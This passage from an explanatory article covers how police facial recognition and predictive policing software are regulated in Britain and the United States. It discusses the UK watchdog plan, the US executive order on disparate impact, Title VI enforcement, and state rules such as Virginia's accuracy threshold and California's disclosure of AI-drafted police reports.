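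William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office the new watchdog is likely to absorb, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessary and proportionate use, who would decide whether a technology works, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had seen forces use live cameras in different ways. If these questions go unanswered, a chief constable could meet the new standard by writing a better justification for the same deployment.

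Ministers may also be overstating the support they received. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the consultation had found people "by and large" supportive, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. But EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reported that the Home Office received 1,261 completed online forms and 588 emails and did not treat them as representative of the public. The random survey from 2025 is better evidence for her claim. The government plans to include the proposals in its Police Reform Bill, so they have not yet changed what police must do.

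### The American order on disparate impact

While Britain plans to require tests for unequal results, the US government has made unequal results matter less in law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate liability for disparate impact "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order, which does not mention police software, directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority and began repealing related rules.

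Its supporters argue that liability for unequal results pushes employers and officials to take race into account to avoid being sued. The concern has some force in policing, where a department whose map accurately followed victims' calls might move patrols away from Black victims to avoid an unequal count. But American law had generally let organisations defend an unequal result by showing that they had a good reason for the practice, so they did not always have to equalise their numbers to avoid liability.

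Claims that police software discriminates can rely on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most police departments. The Justice Department's rules under Title VI covered disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under the disparate-impact rules, so people relied on the department to enforce them. In 2023 EPIC asked the department to investigate whether cities' use of ShotSpotter broke Title VI. The department repealed the disparate-impact rules in December 2025.

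Residents can still sue under the Constitution, but they have to prove that officials intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1976, in a case about a written test that Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police failed about four times as often as white applicants. In 1979 it added that officials must have chosen a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A police department that defended a racial disparity as PredPol's chief executive did, by arguing that patrols protect residents, would probably win.

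The neutral-tool narrative has a legal advantage in the United States that has little to do with whether it is true. A program that leaves out race gives a plaintiff almost no evidence of intent to discriminate, even if it sends most patrols to Black neighborhoods. The inherent-racism narrative is hard to use in court because a judge needs evidence of what the people who chose the software intended.

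Federal officials have also changed how they investigate police. In May 2025 the Justice Department dropped its lawsuits against the Minneapolis and Louisville police departments and accused earlier investigators of confusing statistical disparities with deliberate discrimination. Some states still allow lawsuits over unequal results. Illinois lets residents sue public bodies over practices with a racially discriminatory effect, so the same predictive policing map could be easier to challenge in Chicago than in many other cities.

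### State rules on police AI

State lawmakers have mostly treated police AI as fixable. In 2022, Virginia replaced its ban with a rule requiring police software to find the right person at least 98 percent of the time in federal tests, with little variation between demographic groups. The rule addresses the complaint about unequal accuracy, but a high rate of correct matches does not guarantee a low rate of false ones, as the test of the old British database software showed.

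Several states now forbid arrests based only on a face match, according to Rutgers' *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026). This rule alone might not have protected Robert Williams, because police could have counted the photo line-up as further evidence. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match followed by a line-up.

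A rule of this kind is hard to enforce if facial recognition searches are not disclosed. The ACLU of Wisconsin requested records of 16 cases that Milwaukee police had presented as successes for the technology. The police reports in a handful of them did not mention it. Amanda Merkwae, the group's advocacy director, said defence lawyers had told her that prosecutors sometimes failed to disclose its use. Maryland's 2024 law requires prosecutors to tell the defence about a search.

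California has applied the same idea to police reports. Since January 2026, officers who use AI to write a report have had to say so in the report, and their department has had to keep the first draft. Defence lawyers can use the draft to check whether a damaging detail came from the software or the officer. The rule applies without proof that the software is biased, so it could help a defendant of any race.

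There is little evidence so far of how well these laws work. Police do not count searches and mistaken arrests consistently across the country, so researchers cannot tell whether wrongful arrests have fallen in states that require corroboration. Watford reported in June 2026 that many legislatures and departments were still writing their rules, while police were already using AI to sort body-camera footage, jail calls and social media records.
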